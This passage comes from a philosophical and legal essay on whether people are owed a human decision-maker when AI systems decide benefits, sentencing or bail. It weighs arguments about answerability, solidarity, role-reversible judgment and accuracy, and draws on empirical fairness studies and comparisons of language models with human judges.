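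She also objects that machines rely on statistics about people who resemble the claimant in some respects, when the claimant deserves a judgment about her own case. This objection seems overstated, because a doctor also reasons from how similar patients have fared, and a program that applies the benefit rules to the claimant's own medical letters is dealing with her case.

Susienka restricts her argument to people whose existing roles give them duties to the person concerned, such as judges to defendants, doctors to patients and citizens to one another. This restriction helps explain why a human decision can be something people are owed, as well as something valuable. If a court hands sentencing over to a program, a particular judge no longer does something she owed the convicted man, so he has a complaint against someone even if the sentence is right.

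The drawback is that the argument then depends on which roles happen to exist. A disability claimant who has always dealt with a benefits officer may be able to say that the officer owes her a decision. If a government creates a new benefit and automates it from the first day, no officer ever had that duty. Susienka could appeal instead to what citizens owe one another, but that relationship covers nearly every public decision, so it does little to identify which ones need a human.

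Her second claim is about the person who hands the decision over. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, she holds that people thrive partly by taking "effective responsibility" for their society, and that they lose the capacity for it if they stop. A judge who has to impose a harsh mandatory sentence on the defendant in front of them must face the question of whether the law is good, but perhaps nobody faces that question if a program imposes the sentence.

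This is partly a prediction about what automation does to people, and Susienka offers no measurements to support it. Even if it is true, harm to judges may be a good reason for a society to keep human judges, but the convicted man can hardly claim a human decision because making it would be good for the judge. Susienka also doesn't want to stop people from choosing AI judges, for example because their country's courts have long treated people like them unfairly. Her argument therefore seems to support a choice of decision-maker more than a ban on AI judges.

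### Answering for the system and answering for the case

One might reply that the people who built an automated system, or chose to use it, answer for its decisions. Whether they can is the subject of a large literature on *responsibility gaps*, cases in which a machine causes an outcome and no one is properly responsible for it. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the legal philosopher John Danaher traces the worry to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, who pointed out that people normally attribute a machine's errors to its makers or owners, and that this makes less sense when the machine learns its behaviour from experience.

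In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze explains the gap using two conditions that philosophers commonly place on responsibility: a person must have been in control of what they did and in a position to know what they were doing. A manager who lets an opaque program refuse claims unsupervised does not control any particular refusal and cannot predict it. Many people also contribute to such a system, so each one's share of responsibility may be tiny.

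Goetze proposes that developers and deployers take responsibility anyway, as parents do for their children. A parent may not be to blame for a window their child broke, but should still apologise and help to put it right. Developers and deployers should likewise explain a system's decisions, correct its mistakes, apologise to those it harms, and replace it if they cannot explain it. This is sensible advice when a system has done harm, but the claimant was correctly refused, so there is nothing to repair.

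Tasioulas agrees that humans are responsible for designing and adopting these systems, but he distinguishes answering for a system from answering for a case. The head of the agency can defend the program's record to everyone it affects as a group, while a judge answers more directly and personally, to one person for one decision. Tasioulas argues that automation removes this personal kind of responsibility, even if someone is responsible for the system as a whole.

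After a machine has refused a claim, a manager could read the claimant's file, agree with the refusal and undertake to defend it. She would then be answering for the case. If that is enough, answerability requires only that some human be ready to adopt the decision as their own, and an appeal might provide this even though a machine decided first. It is a separate question whether someone who reads a file with the machine's answer attached really decides.

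Institutions pose a harder problem because they often answer for decisions that no individual made. A central bank's committee may choose an interest rate that was nobody's first choice, and the bank can still explain and defend it. The benefits agency could likewise write "we have decided" in its letter, defend the refusal in court, and treat later claimants the same way.

Tasioulas could reply that the committee members at least thought about the interest rate, whereas nobody at the agency thought about the claimant. But when a parliament cuts a benefit by five per cent, nobody thinks about the individual claimant either. Perhaps the difference is that the cut applies to every recipient and expresses no judgment about her. Even so, a parking fine is a judgment about one driver, and few people mind that only the council answers for it.

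Juries raise another problem for the argument. Jurors consider the accused individually, but in common-law countries they usually give no reasons, and nobody can make them defend the verdict. If Tasioulas is right to admire juries, a decision can be legitimate without anyone being answerable for it in his full sense. Answerability then seems to be one good among several, and one that a fair procedure can sometimes do without.

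### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An agency may create a *moral crumple zone* if it puts an officer's name on its machine's decisions so that somebody answers for them.

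Her examples are accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error for the partial meltdown. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the local police chief soon said the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were off while Uber's software drove.

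The operators did make mistakes, and the safety driver had been looking down, but Elish argues that the blame was out of proportion to the control they had. She is writing about press coverage and public perception rather than legal liability. She thinks structural features of these systems produce this pattern, so it can arise even when no one is looking for a scapegoat.

Something similar could happen to the officer who approves four hundred drafts a day. If journalists discover that the program has wrongly refused thousands of people, the agency can discipline him because his signature is on the letters. But he can't answer a claimant who asks why he refused her, because he never judged her case. And since blame usually follows a failure, an arrangement for assigning it does nothing for someone whose refusal was correct.

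### Choices nobody should have to answer for

Most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them, but Danaher thinks some are welcome. He is concerned with *tragic choices*, in which obligations or values conflict and every resolution leaves something morally wrong behind. His examples include doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who had to decide which patients would get a ventilator.

People cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that the choices were not tragic, by delegating them, or by making them and living with the result. People who make the choice themselves may feel guilty and be blamed by others who would have chosen differently. Delegating to another person passes the distress on. Machines, at least for now, feel no distress, so delegating to a machine can spare everyone that distress. Danaher argues that this works only if people accept that nobody is responsible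 for the outcome. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to rely on, and he warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral choices.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not remove responsibility. On his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is painful, as when two sides hand their dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that perhaps nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice.

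Delegation also risks *agency laundering*, in which people hide their own responsibility behind a machine. Danaher would require institutions to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. If a system then caused serious unexpected harm, insurance funds could compensate the people affected.

Much of this is an argument against blame, and answerability need not involve blame. A doctor can explain to a dead man's family why the ventilator went to someone else, and defend that choice, without anyone thinking she did wrong. Danaher would relieve her of this task too, but that would be worse for the family. They lost someone to a decision that could reasonably have gone the other way, which seems a strong reason to want somebody to answer for it. Danaher even suggests that a deliberately opaque system may sometimes be better, because nobody has to examine how it trades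 one value against another. Such a system would leave the family without an explanation or anyone to ask for one.

His argument doesn't apply to most disability claims, since a statute usually sets the criteria and an officer can apply them without moral tragedy. It might apply to some prison sentences, and it certainly applies to rationing scarce treatment.

### If machines could make commitments

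Tasioulas bases his claim on AI as he knew it in 2023 and on the more general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell expects. Russell treats intelligence as skill in achieving given goals, so a very intelligent machine might have no goal except making paper clips. Such a machine would not evaluate its goals, so it could not commit itself to the law for good reasons.

Language models don't clearly fit this account. A current model can discuss whether a benefit rule is just, decline an instruction on moral grounds, defend a refusal when challenged, and change its answer in response to a good objection. People disagree about whether any of this amounts to making a commitment.

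One view is that an agent is committed to a position if it reliably keeps to it when that is inconvenient, treats like cases alike, and gives way to good objections but not to bad ones. A company can commit itself to a contract in roughly this way without feeling anything. Danaher reports a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems like organised groups, which in List's view can be morally and legally responsible. If this is right, engineers could try to build an answerable machine, and an agency could test whether the machine stood by its refusals for good reasons.

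On the opposing view, a commitment binds only someone who has something to lose by breaking it, and software that decides benefits claims has no career or reputation to protect. The agency can also retrain the software so that it no longer holds the same position, which leaves nobody to answer for its earlier refusals. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), argue that the debate about responsibility gaps repeats an older one about how much the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. If answerability requires being a fitting target of resentment, consistent behaviour may not be enough, and a machine may need to understand or even feel what the resentment is about.

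Retraining looks like a solvable problem, because an agency could keep an unchanged copy of the model for as long as its decisions stood. Whether a machine feels anything is a much harder question, because there is no agreed way to tell. The argument from answerability therefore supports requiring a human decision-maker now more strongly than it supports requiring one permanently.

Susienka doubts that AI will become capable of bearing moral weight, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability. She adds that even if it could, people would still have to ask whether they should hand these decisions to an agent that lacks the obligations humans have to one another.

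## Why solidarity can require a human decision-maker

Suppose engineers built a program that gave the disability claimant its real reasons for refusing her, defended the refusal when she challenged it, and reversed it if she showed it was wrong. The program would offer both explainability and answerability. But it has never been ill or applied for anything, and no court can put it on trial. Ober and Tasioulas think the claimant would still lack a third value, which they call solidarity.

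*Solidarity* is a relation between a decision-maker and a decision subject who meet as fellow human beings or fellow citizens. In his chapter on the rule of law, Tasioulas calls it reciprocity, which he defines as the mutual recognition and exercise of rational agency (the capacity to act for reasons), not as a bargain that benefits both sides. When a judge tries a man for robbery, she guides her decision by the same law that could have guided his conduct, and each can see that the other is capable of following it. Both must answer to the law, she for how she judges him and he for the robbery.

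Solidarity is different from kindness, though people easily confuse them. Empathy is feeling, or at least imagining, what someone else is going through. A judge who feels nothing for a convicted man still shows solidarity if she follows his lawyer's argument, takes it seriously, and explains in her reasons where it failed. Pitying him would not make up for failing to listen. Courtesy is even further from solidarity, since a chatbot can be more polite than a clerk.

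Mercy is leniency out of compassion. It differs from solidarity because it makes the sentence lighter, while a judge can show complete solidarity and still impose the full term. Tasioulas treats mercy as separate from the rule of law. He also points out that legal rules can be merciful, for example when sentencing guidelines allow a shorter term for repentance. A program could apply a rule like that, so some mercy is possible without a human judge.

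Solidarity also differs from answerability. A jury is barely answerable to the accused, because nobody can make it defend its verdict, but the jurors are ordinary people who live under the law they are applying to him. That shared position probably explains the appeal of juries better than answerability does.

### Plato's doctors and the two levels of solidarity

Plato's free doctor works with the patient and the patient's friends as partners. He explains the treatment and also learns from the patient. Something similar can happen in a benefits office. A claimant answering a question on the form says that she can cook a meal, but that she then spends two days in bed. A good officer realises that the question was the wrong one. The claimant has helped to work out her own case, even if the officer refuses her claim.

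The slave doctor has no such conversations. According to Plato, slave doctors mostly treated slaves, so doctor and patient shared a legal status but were still not partners. A decision-maker therefore has to engage with the person affected, and it isn't enough to be the same kind of being or to have the same place in society. Tasioulas says that the slave doctor has a capacity for reasoning but fails to use and respect it, whereas an AI system lacks the capacity altogether. Whether current AI lacks it is as hard to settle as whether current AI can make commitments.

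Tasioulas distinguishes two levels of reciprocity. At the *cosmopolitan* level, judge and judged are both human beings trying to act in line with genuine reasons, including those the law gives them. At the *political* level, they are members of the same community trying to act in line with the reasons its own law gives them. Tasioulas sees a trial as a kind of institutionalised dialogue, in which the parties make their case and the judge gives reasons that show he has considered it. A jury also involves citizens with no legal training.

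A human right belongs to everyone, so it has to rest on solidarity at the cosmopolitan level, among all people. Solidarity at the political level would support only a right to be judged by fellow citizens. Some small countries appoint foreign judges, and no one thinks this violates the litigants' human rights.

If solidarity at the cosmopolitan level depends on the capacity to respond to reasons, a sufficiently advanced machine might qualify, and the right would no longer require a human. Membership of a political community is harder for a machine to acquire, because it depends on a shared life under shared laws as well as on ability, but it cannot support a right for everybody. Solidarity therefore supports a permanent right to a human decision for everybody only if being human matters in itself, and not just because humans are so far the only judges who can reason about right and wrong.

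### Role-reversible judgment

The American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reason why it might. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror can look at the accused and think "there but for the grace of God go I", and this makes judgment a form of self-rule. The premises are roughly these:

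1. In a democracy, judgment should be something people do to themselves as a community, and not something an outside power does to them.
2. It has this character only if the people who judge are themselves exposed to the same process and its effects.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
4. So judgment by a machine is not self-rule, however good its decisions are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that their argument implies the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), they say the argument would hold even if machines became demonstrably better in every utilitarian sense.

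The second premise is the questionable one, because human decision-makers don't always meet its condition either. A judge with a secure post is unlikely ever to stand trial for robbery, but if she robbed a shop, she would face the same courts and sentencing law as anybody else. She meets the condition if legal liability is enough. If decision-makers must also be able to picture themselves in the dock, a judge from a comfortable background may not meet it, and a juror from the defendant's neighbourhood meets it more easily. It makes sense, then, that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the criminal jury trial as their paradigm case.

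An official who decides asylum claims is normally a citizen of the country, so they could not be a refugee there. They might one day have to flee and seek protection elsewhere, which may be enough for some fellow feeling. But the official's decision isn't self-rule for the asylum seeker, because she has no vote in the country and, if refused, probably never will. Few people have more at stake in an official decision, so an argument that gives her one of the weakest claims to a human decision-maker cannot be the whole basis of a human right.

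A bank's loan officer is more exposed than the judge to decisions like his own, since he may well apply for a mortgage himself and have another bank turn him down. But a bank does not govern its customers, and refusing them credit is not a form of self-rule. The argument therefore hardly applies to private companies, although Ober and Tasioulas want the right they propose to cover loans and hiring.

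Role-reversal works best for disability benefits because the officer, like anyone else, could fall ill and would then have to apply to the same agency under the same rules.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is an ideal of democratic government but thinks it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. If so, a democracy may need role-reversibility only while its judges are human. One of these ends could be restraint, since people have more reason to reject a harsh practice if they may have to live under it themselves. A machine has no wealth or class to protect, so it may not need this restraint. Legislators who adopted AI judges would also have to live under their decisions.

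That is a good reply if role-reversal matters only for its effects. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson deny that it does, but they also say that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. The appeal to mercy makes their argument less secure. A judge who imagines herself in the defendant's place may become more lenient, or she may decide that she would never have done such a thing and become harsher. Someone would have to measure outcomes to find out which happens more often.

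### Being treated as data

Others base the complaint on dignity. Shany names "lack of humanity" and opacity as distinctive features of AI that existing human rights law cannot fully capture.

If the complaint that a machine judges only a person's data shadow means just that the machine has too little information about her, more data would resolve it. The same complaint would apply to an officer with a two-page form, and a program that reads every letter in the file may have much more information about the claimant than he does.

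The complaint is harder to answer if it concerns what the machine can recognise. An officer who treats a claimant as a number ignores what he can see, and she can protest to him that she is a person. A machine may be unable to recognise her as a person, which would leave her with nobody to protest to. People who object to machine rule for this reason sometimes call it humiliating, but humiliation usually requires someone to inflict it, and a camera that records a car in an unpaid parking bay does not humiliate the driver.

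The people who assign her to the machine might, however. A bank might give its wealthy customers a personal adviser and leave everyone else to a program, or a government might keep human officials for tax disputes and automate disability benefit. The claimant could reasonably take this to mean that she isn't worth an official's time. This seems the most convincing version of the dignity argument, but it is an argument against unequal treatment. If machines decided everyone's cases, much of the insult would disappear.

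A talk listed on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, compares dignity with two other possible grounds for a right to a human decision. One is the wish to be judged by an agent who can grasp and explain moral reasons. The other is that human decisions are part of exercising certain democratic values and help people exercise them. Tasioulas's two levels roughly match these two grounds. According to the talk's abstract, a right to a human decision is surprisingly hard, though not impossible, to justify, and may give people "considerably more than we bargained for". For example, if a claimant has a right to someone who grasps moral reasons, an officer who ticks boxes without thinking violates it too. The speaker also suggests broader principles of justice may often do more than an individual right. A claimant might gain more from a properly funded benefits system than from a right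 to see one overworked official.

### How people rate human and machine judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether people regard machine judges as less fair than human ones. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans read a short story about a man seeking a decision. He wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, asked for bail, or was awaiting sentence for manslaughter, and he lost in every version. Some participants read that a human had decided and others that an algorithm had, and the stories described both as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether the man had a hearing and whether people could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result.

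On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided than when a human did. A hearing and an understandable decision each added about 0.3 points. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail version with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points. Hearings and understandable decisions again added about 0.3 points each, and neither raised the human's rating significantly more than the algorithm's. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision was rated about as fair as a human who did neither.

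So most people in these samples probably see human judges as fairer, but by less than a tenth of the scale's range. Solidarity also probably doesn't explain much of the difference. If it did, we would expect a wider gap for a prison sentence than for a camera. The researchers found no significant difference between the scenarios, although with three scenarios and 1,710 people they could easily have missed a small one.

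Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap in the second experiment four beliefs explained. The belief that humans are more accurate explained 29% of it, and the belief that they are more thorough explained 27%. The belief that a human better understood John's perspective explained 12%, and the belief that he had more chance to voice his arguments explained only 2%. These estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions that the researchers could not check. None of the four beliefs is quite the same as solidarity, so solidarity might explain some of the remaining gap, but unfamiliarity with machine judges might too.

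German participants reacted similarly. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) gave 4,250 people three stories about public decisions: an Afghan asylum seeker wants to move to a centre near his sister, a mother applies for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applies for a master's degree. Participants learned whether a human or a machine had decided, and they got no reasons, an empty reference to the "applicable regulations", an abstract rule, or one of two kinds of explanation tailored to the case. Tailored explanations made both humans and machines seem fairer, but the improvement was larger for machines and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two.

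The newest experiments add a human who reviews the machine's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants across two experiments to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm but had the final say. The human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to a seminar notice of the same title from NJB, a Dutch law journal. Adding a human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was brief. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as significantly less fair, in both procedure and treatment of the parties, but rated hybrid decisions much like human ones.

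### Preferring a human and being owed one

These participants read about someone else's case and reported how fair a procedure seemed. That doesn't establish what the person in the story is owed. A defendant may strongly prefer a judge who shares his religion, but the court does not wrong him by assigning one who doesn't. Someone who has never heard of legal aid can still have a right to it.

The results on brief review show how far people's ratings can diverge from solidarity. An officer who glances at the machine's draft and signs it has had no exchange with the claimant and given her no part in working out her case. If ratings tracked solidarity, brief review should have scored much lower than thorough review, but it did not. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate. An agency that designed its procedures around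 such ratings would conclude that having one person sign every decision was enough.

An article in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot make people feel heard, because they compute rather than deliberate. In the robot court experiments, a hearing before an algorithm raised fairness ratings. That counts somewhat against the claim, though participants only read about the hearing. The article may also distinguish computing from deliberating too sharply, since current language models can change their answers in response to arguments. Still, people can feel heard without being heard, whether the judge is an algorithm or a human who only appears to listen.

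Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If machine judges seem unfair, compliance may fall, even if the perception is mistaken. This reason for keeping human judges depends on outcomes, and it holds only while people think machine judges are unfair.

The gap may not last. Chen and colleagues expect that it could shrink or even reverse where researchers can show that algorithms are more accurate, because beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explain much of it. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people already preferred automated decisions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. The robot court experiments also predate the wide use of chatbots, though the studies published in 2026 still found a gap.

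If people stopped minding automated decisions, something could still be missing, because people get used to losing things they are owed. But defenders of solidarity rely quite heavily on what people now say they value, such as juries and a day in court. If they treat today's preference for humans as evidence of a real value, they can't dismiss its disappearance as mere habit without an independent reason to trust the earlier judgment more. One such reason would be that the people who made it had experienced both kinds of procedure.

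### Officials who show no solidarity

Many claimants get a rushed officer who reads from a script and may treat them with contempt, rather than anyone like Plato's free doctor. Tasioulas appeals to hope here, as he does for explanations, arguing that human judgment at least makes reciprocity possible.

That is little comfort to the claimant, but it changes what she can demand. She can tell him that he isn't listening, and the complaint makes sense because he could listen. She can also demand that the agency give him enough time to do so. The argument from solidarity therefore supports having officials with the time and training to hear people out, and gives little support to a rule that only requires a human to decide. Tasioulas himself allows that reciprocity can lose some or all of its value if decisions systematically depart from the law, or if the law is grossly unjust.

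The objection is more serious for people whom officials treat badly as a group. Solidarity depends on the judge seeing the person in front of her as a fellow human being or fellow citizen. A man from a despised minority may have good reason to think she doesn't, and may prefer a machine's indifference to her hostility. Telling him that she can recognise him as an equal could make things worse, since it means she is choosing not to.

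In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding a human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between an algorithm and a human judge for White and for conservative participants, but only narrowed it for Black liberals. One possible explanation is that people who distrust the justice system are less easily reassured by a human's approval at the end of an automated process. This is a reason to doubt token oversight, but it doesn't support the idea that these people would rather have the machine decide alone.

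Individuals still differ, and a man who expects hostility from a human judge knows more about his own situation than we can learn from a survey. If he is owed solidarity, it is odd to make him seek it from someone who is likely to withhold it. For him, the argument supports at most a right to choose a human judge.

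## The case for the better decision, whoever makes it

A man who expects a hostile judge may also want a machine because it might be more likely to get his case right. Some legal scholars think this should be the main consideration for everybody, and that people should get the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 200 disability claims in every 10,000, and human officers wrongly refuse 500. A claimant who qualifies but insists on a human officer would then have a worse chance of getting the money.

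### Huq's case against the right

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers governments that use machine learning to hand out benefits or coerce people. He argues that people choose the goal, design and training data of every such program, so a right to some human involvement would rule out almost no programs. He therefore takes the right to require human judgment after the program has classified someone, or instead of the program. Huq then examines four groups of reasons for the right and rejects them all.

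The first is accuracy. Huq points out that American courts judge the accuracy of a procedure as a whole. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some of those they convict will be innocent, so a mistake does not by itself show that the procedure wronged anyone. Accuracy therefore supports a right to a human decision only if humans make fewer mistakes overall than machines, and Huq thinks humans usually make more in tasks both can do.

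The second group concerns the person's own part in the decision. Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who didn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when someone checked. Huq replies that a reviewer who corrects some mistakes like this will also reverse some correct refusals, and that wealth and education may predict who asks for a review better than the merits of the case do. If the law fixes in advance which facts count, other facts can't help the applicant. And if the program lacks a fact it needs, the agency should correct the program for everybody.

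These replies apply better to some errors than to others. If a program consistently misreads one kind of medical letter, fixing the program helps every claimant with such a letter, including those who would never have complained. But Taylor's problem was a false record about her, which better training data would not have corrected. She needed a way to get the record changed. A person could have done that, though a second program that accepted corrections might have done as well.

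Huq also considers people who want to take part in a decision even if it won't change the result. He doubts that this serves their dignity, since an official who judges someone in a few minutes may humiliate or dislike her. People who hope for mercy have no better claim to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

The third group concerns how a state ought to act. One demand is that the state give reasons for its decisions. Huq answers that states often give none, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that the designers of a program build their reasons into it beforehand. Another demand is that the state judge people on their own conduct and not on statistics about others. Huq illustrates the difference with a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Someone in another room who guesses that the screen is blue will usually be right, but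 he would have guessed the same if it had been red, while someone looking at it would have seen the difference. Punishing people on statistical evidence deters nobody, since behaving well would not have changed the evidence. Huq accepts that this matters when a court assigns blame for a past act, but he says that most government programs make predictions, and that a program can use individual evidence too.

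The last group concerns effects on society. Human officials slow the use of state power and leave room for the law to develop. Huq takes these effects seriously, but he thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to protect everyone by invoking a right, and that regular audits would be more dependable.

Huq's conclusion covers only whether any of these reasons supports a *general* right, while Ober and Tasioulas claim a qualified one. He also doesn't quite address answerability, because designers who build their reasons into a program can answer for the system but not for a particular refusal.

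Huq also accepts large limits on machines, which he says should not decide when there is too little data, when there is nothing measurable to predict, or when the decision has an ethical component. Deciding how many years a robbery deserves is an ethical matter, so Huq and Tasioulas would probably both leave it to a judge. For Huq, though, this is a limit of the technology that would disappear if machines became good at ethical questions. In 2020 he thought this would not happen in the foreseeable future. That assumption is less safe now that language models can argue about such questions at length, although a model that argues well about ethics may still judge badly.

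### A well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose a program estimates how likely each of 1,000 claimants is to meet the rules for disability benefit. It gives 500 an 80% chance and the other 500 a 20% chance. If 400 of the first group and 100 of the second qualify, the program is perfectly calibrated.

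Calibration doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. If the agency pays everyone this program scores above 50%, it pays 100 people who don't qualify and refuses 100 who do. A program that gave all 1,000 claimants a 50% chance would also be calibrated, since 500 of them qualify, but it wouldn't help the agency tell which ones.

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose the program also scores 1,000 claimants from a poorer region, and gives 200 of them an 80% chance of qualifying and 800 a 20% chance. If it is calibrated there too, 160 people in each score group qualify. The agency refuses the 160 with low scores, half of those who qualify in the region, compared with a fifth in the first region. Huq notes that when groups differ, equalising one common measure of error tends to make another unequal. Replacing the program with human officers would not solve this, because their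 errors fall unevenly as well.

Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. He wants programs that don't rely on flawed data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and are consistent with due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details to later work. A claimant could use such a right to demand a better program, but not a human decision-maker.

The administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese generalises the idea in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. He reads Huq as saying that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. If machines do better on the dimensions that matter, Coglianese thinks this is at least an initial reason against any right to a lower-quality human decision. But if one of those dimensions is whether someone can answer for the decision, defenders of human decisions could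 accept his principle and still disagree with him about most cases.

### Noise

Errors are easier to notice when they point the same way. If an agency refuses too many people with back pain, somebody will eventually see the pattern. *Noise* is variation in judgments that ought to be the same, and it can stay hidden because each decision looks reasonable on its own. Tasioulas takes the idea of noise from a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who distinguish three forms.

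*Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgments. An officer who would award a benefit on most days refuses it the morning after his football team loses. *Level noise* is a difference in average severity, as when one officer approves 40% of claims and a colleague with a similar caseload approves 60%. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people judge particular kinds of case, and it remains even when their averages match. Two officers might each approve half of their claims, but one is stricter about back pain and the other about depression.

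The best-known example comes from the American asylum system. In a study of applications assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. If these two had decided the same 100 cases at those rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83. They are the extremes, and most pairs of judges would differ much less. But for an applicant who fears being killed if she is sent home, the judge she is assigned may affect the decision more than anything she can say.

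Sentencing is another example. Federal guidelines bound American judges to a fairly simple formula until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Huq reports that differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. He treats this as a warning about adding human discretion to an algorithm. Tasioulas would object that discretion isn't inherently noisy. If a judge departs from the formula because a case has features its drafters didn't foresee, and other judges would do the same, the variation is a response to good reasons. Huq doubts this explains much of the increase, and some studies found racial disparities grew as well.

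Sunstein argues that an algorithm has no noise, because the same code gives the same answer to identical cases. This is true of the parking program but not always of language models. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided hypothetical legal disputes. Some of these models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions when the questions were repeated, even though the researchers had turned off the setting that makes a model's answers vary. Newer models seem more consistent, but an agency would have to check this for its own cases.

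A consistent program can still be wrong every time, as Sunstein accepts. One mistaken rule applied to a whole country could do more harm than a few eccentric officers.

### What is known about accuracy

Researchers have often used bail decisions to compare humans with algorithms. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial is mainly predicting whether the defendant will flee or offend. Huq cites a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that algorithms make fewer errors than judges in these decisions. He also cites a study on domestic violence, which estimated that letting a program choose whom to release could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%.

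These comparisons are hard to complete because nobody finds out what a defendant kept in jail would have done outside. Researchers must therefore estimate how the program's choices would have turned out. Judges may also be pursuing other aims, such as keeping a parent with her children, so a program that predicts reoffending better does not necessarily make better decisions overall.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested language models on work closer to what most judges do. They reused experiments that other researchers had run on American federal judges, so they could compare the models with judges who had read the same case files. In the first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had already decided. The files varied in whether precedent favoured the defendant and in whether he seemed remorseful or contemptuous, though his attitude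 was legally irrelevant. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and discount the precedent, while GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded how sympathetic he seemed.

The sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, used a routine dispute about a car accident. A court had valued a woman's injuries at $750,000, and the judge had to decide whether to apply the law of Nebraska, which would give her the full amount, or of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000. In half of the versions, the judge had to follow a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The other half used a looser standard that pointed towards the state where both parties lived. Of 61 federal judges, 52% reached the result that the experiment's designers counted as correct. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time.

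Older models did worse, and GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. Its errors were systematic, with almost no noise. It was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the parties' home state.

The judges' poor result of 52% may not be entirely due to error. They had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. They also seem to have disliked the cap, because 31% of them applied it when, on the designers' reading, 46% should have. Posner and Saran suggest that some were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman, and they doubt that the looser standard has only one correct answer. If it has more than one, the real gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than the gap between their percentages, but some gap probably remains because judges also departed from the firm rule.

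Law students who decided the war crimes case were as faithful to precedent as GPT-4o. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The question is fair for appeal courts, which partly make the law, but less troubling for a benefits office. A claimant who meets the written criteria might be glad to have a law student decide her claim, because she has good reason to want a decision-maker that applies the criteria every time.

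### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Following the law in an experiment is only part of judging, since a judge also has to write an opinion that justifies the result. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh proposes a test of whether a machine can do this, the Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten human judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of ten experts would grade them without knowing which were the machine's. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human in the pool it would replace, so a candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match the average experienced appeal judge rather than the average trial judge.

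The experts grade the opinions on persuasiveness. Volokh reasons that a program able to write a winning brief for either side could write the best case for each result and adopt the result with the more persuasive case. If the experts are persuaded, they have concluded that the result is right.

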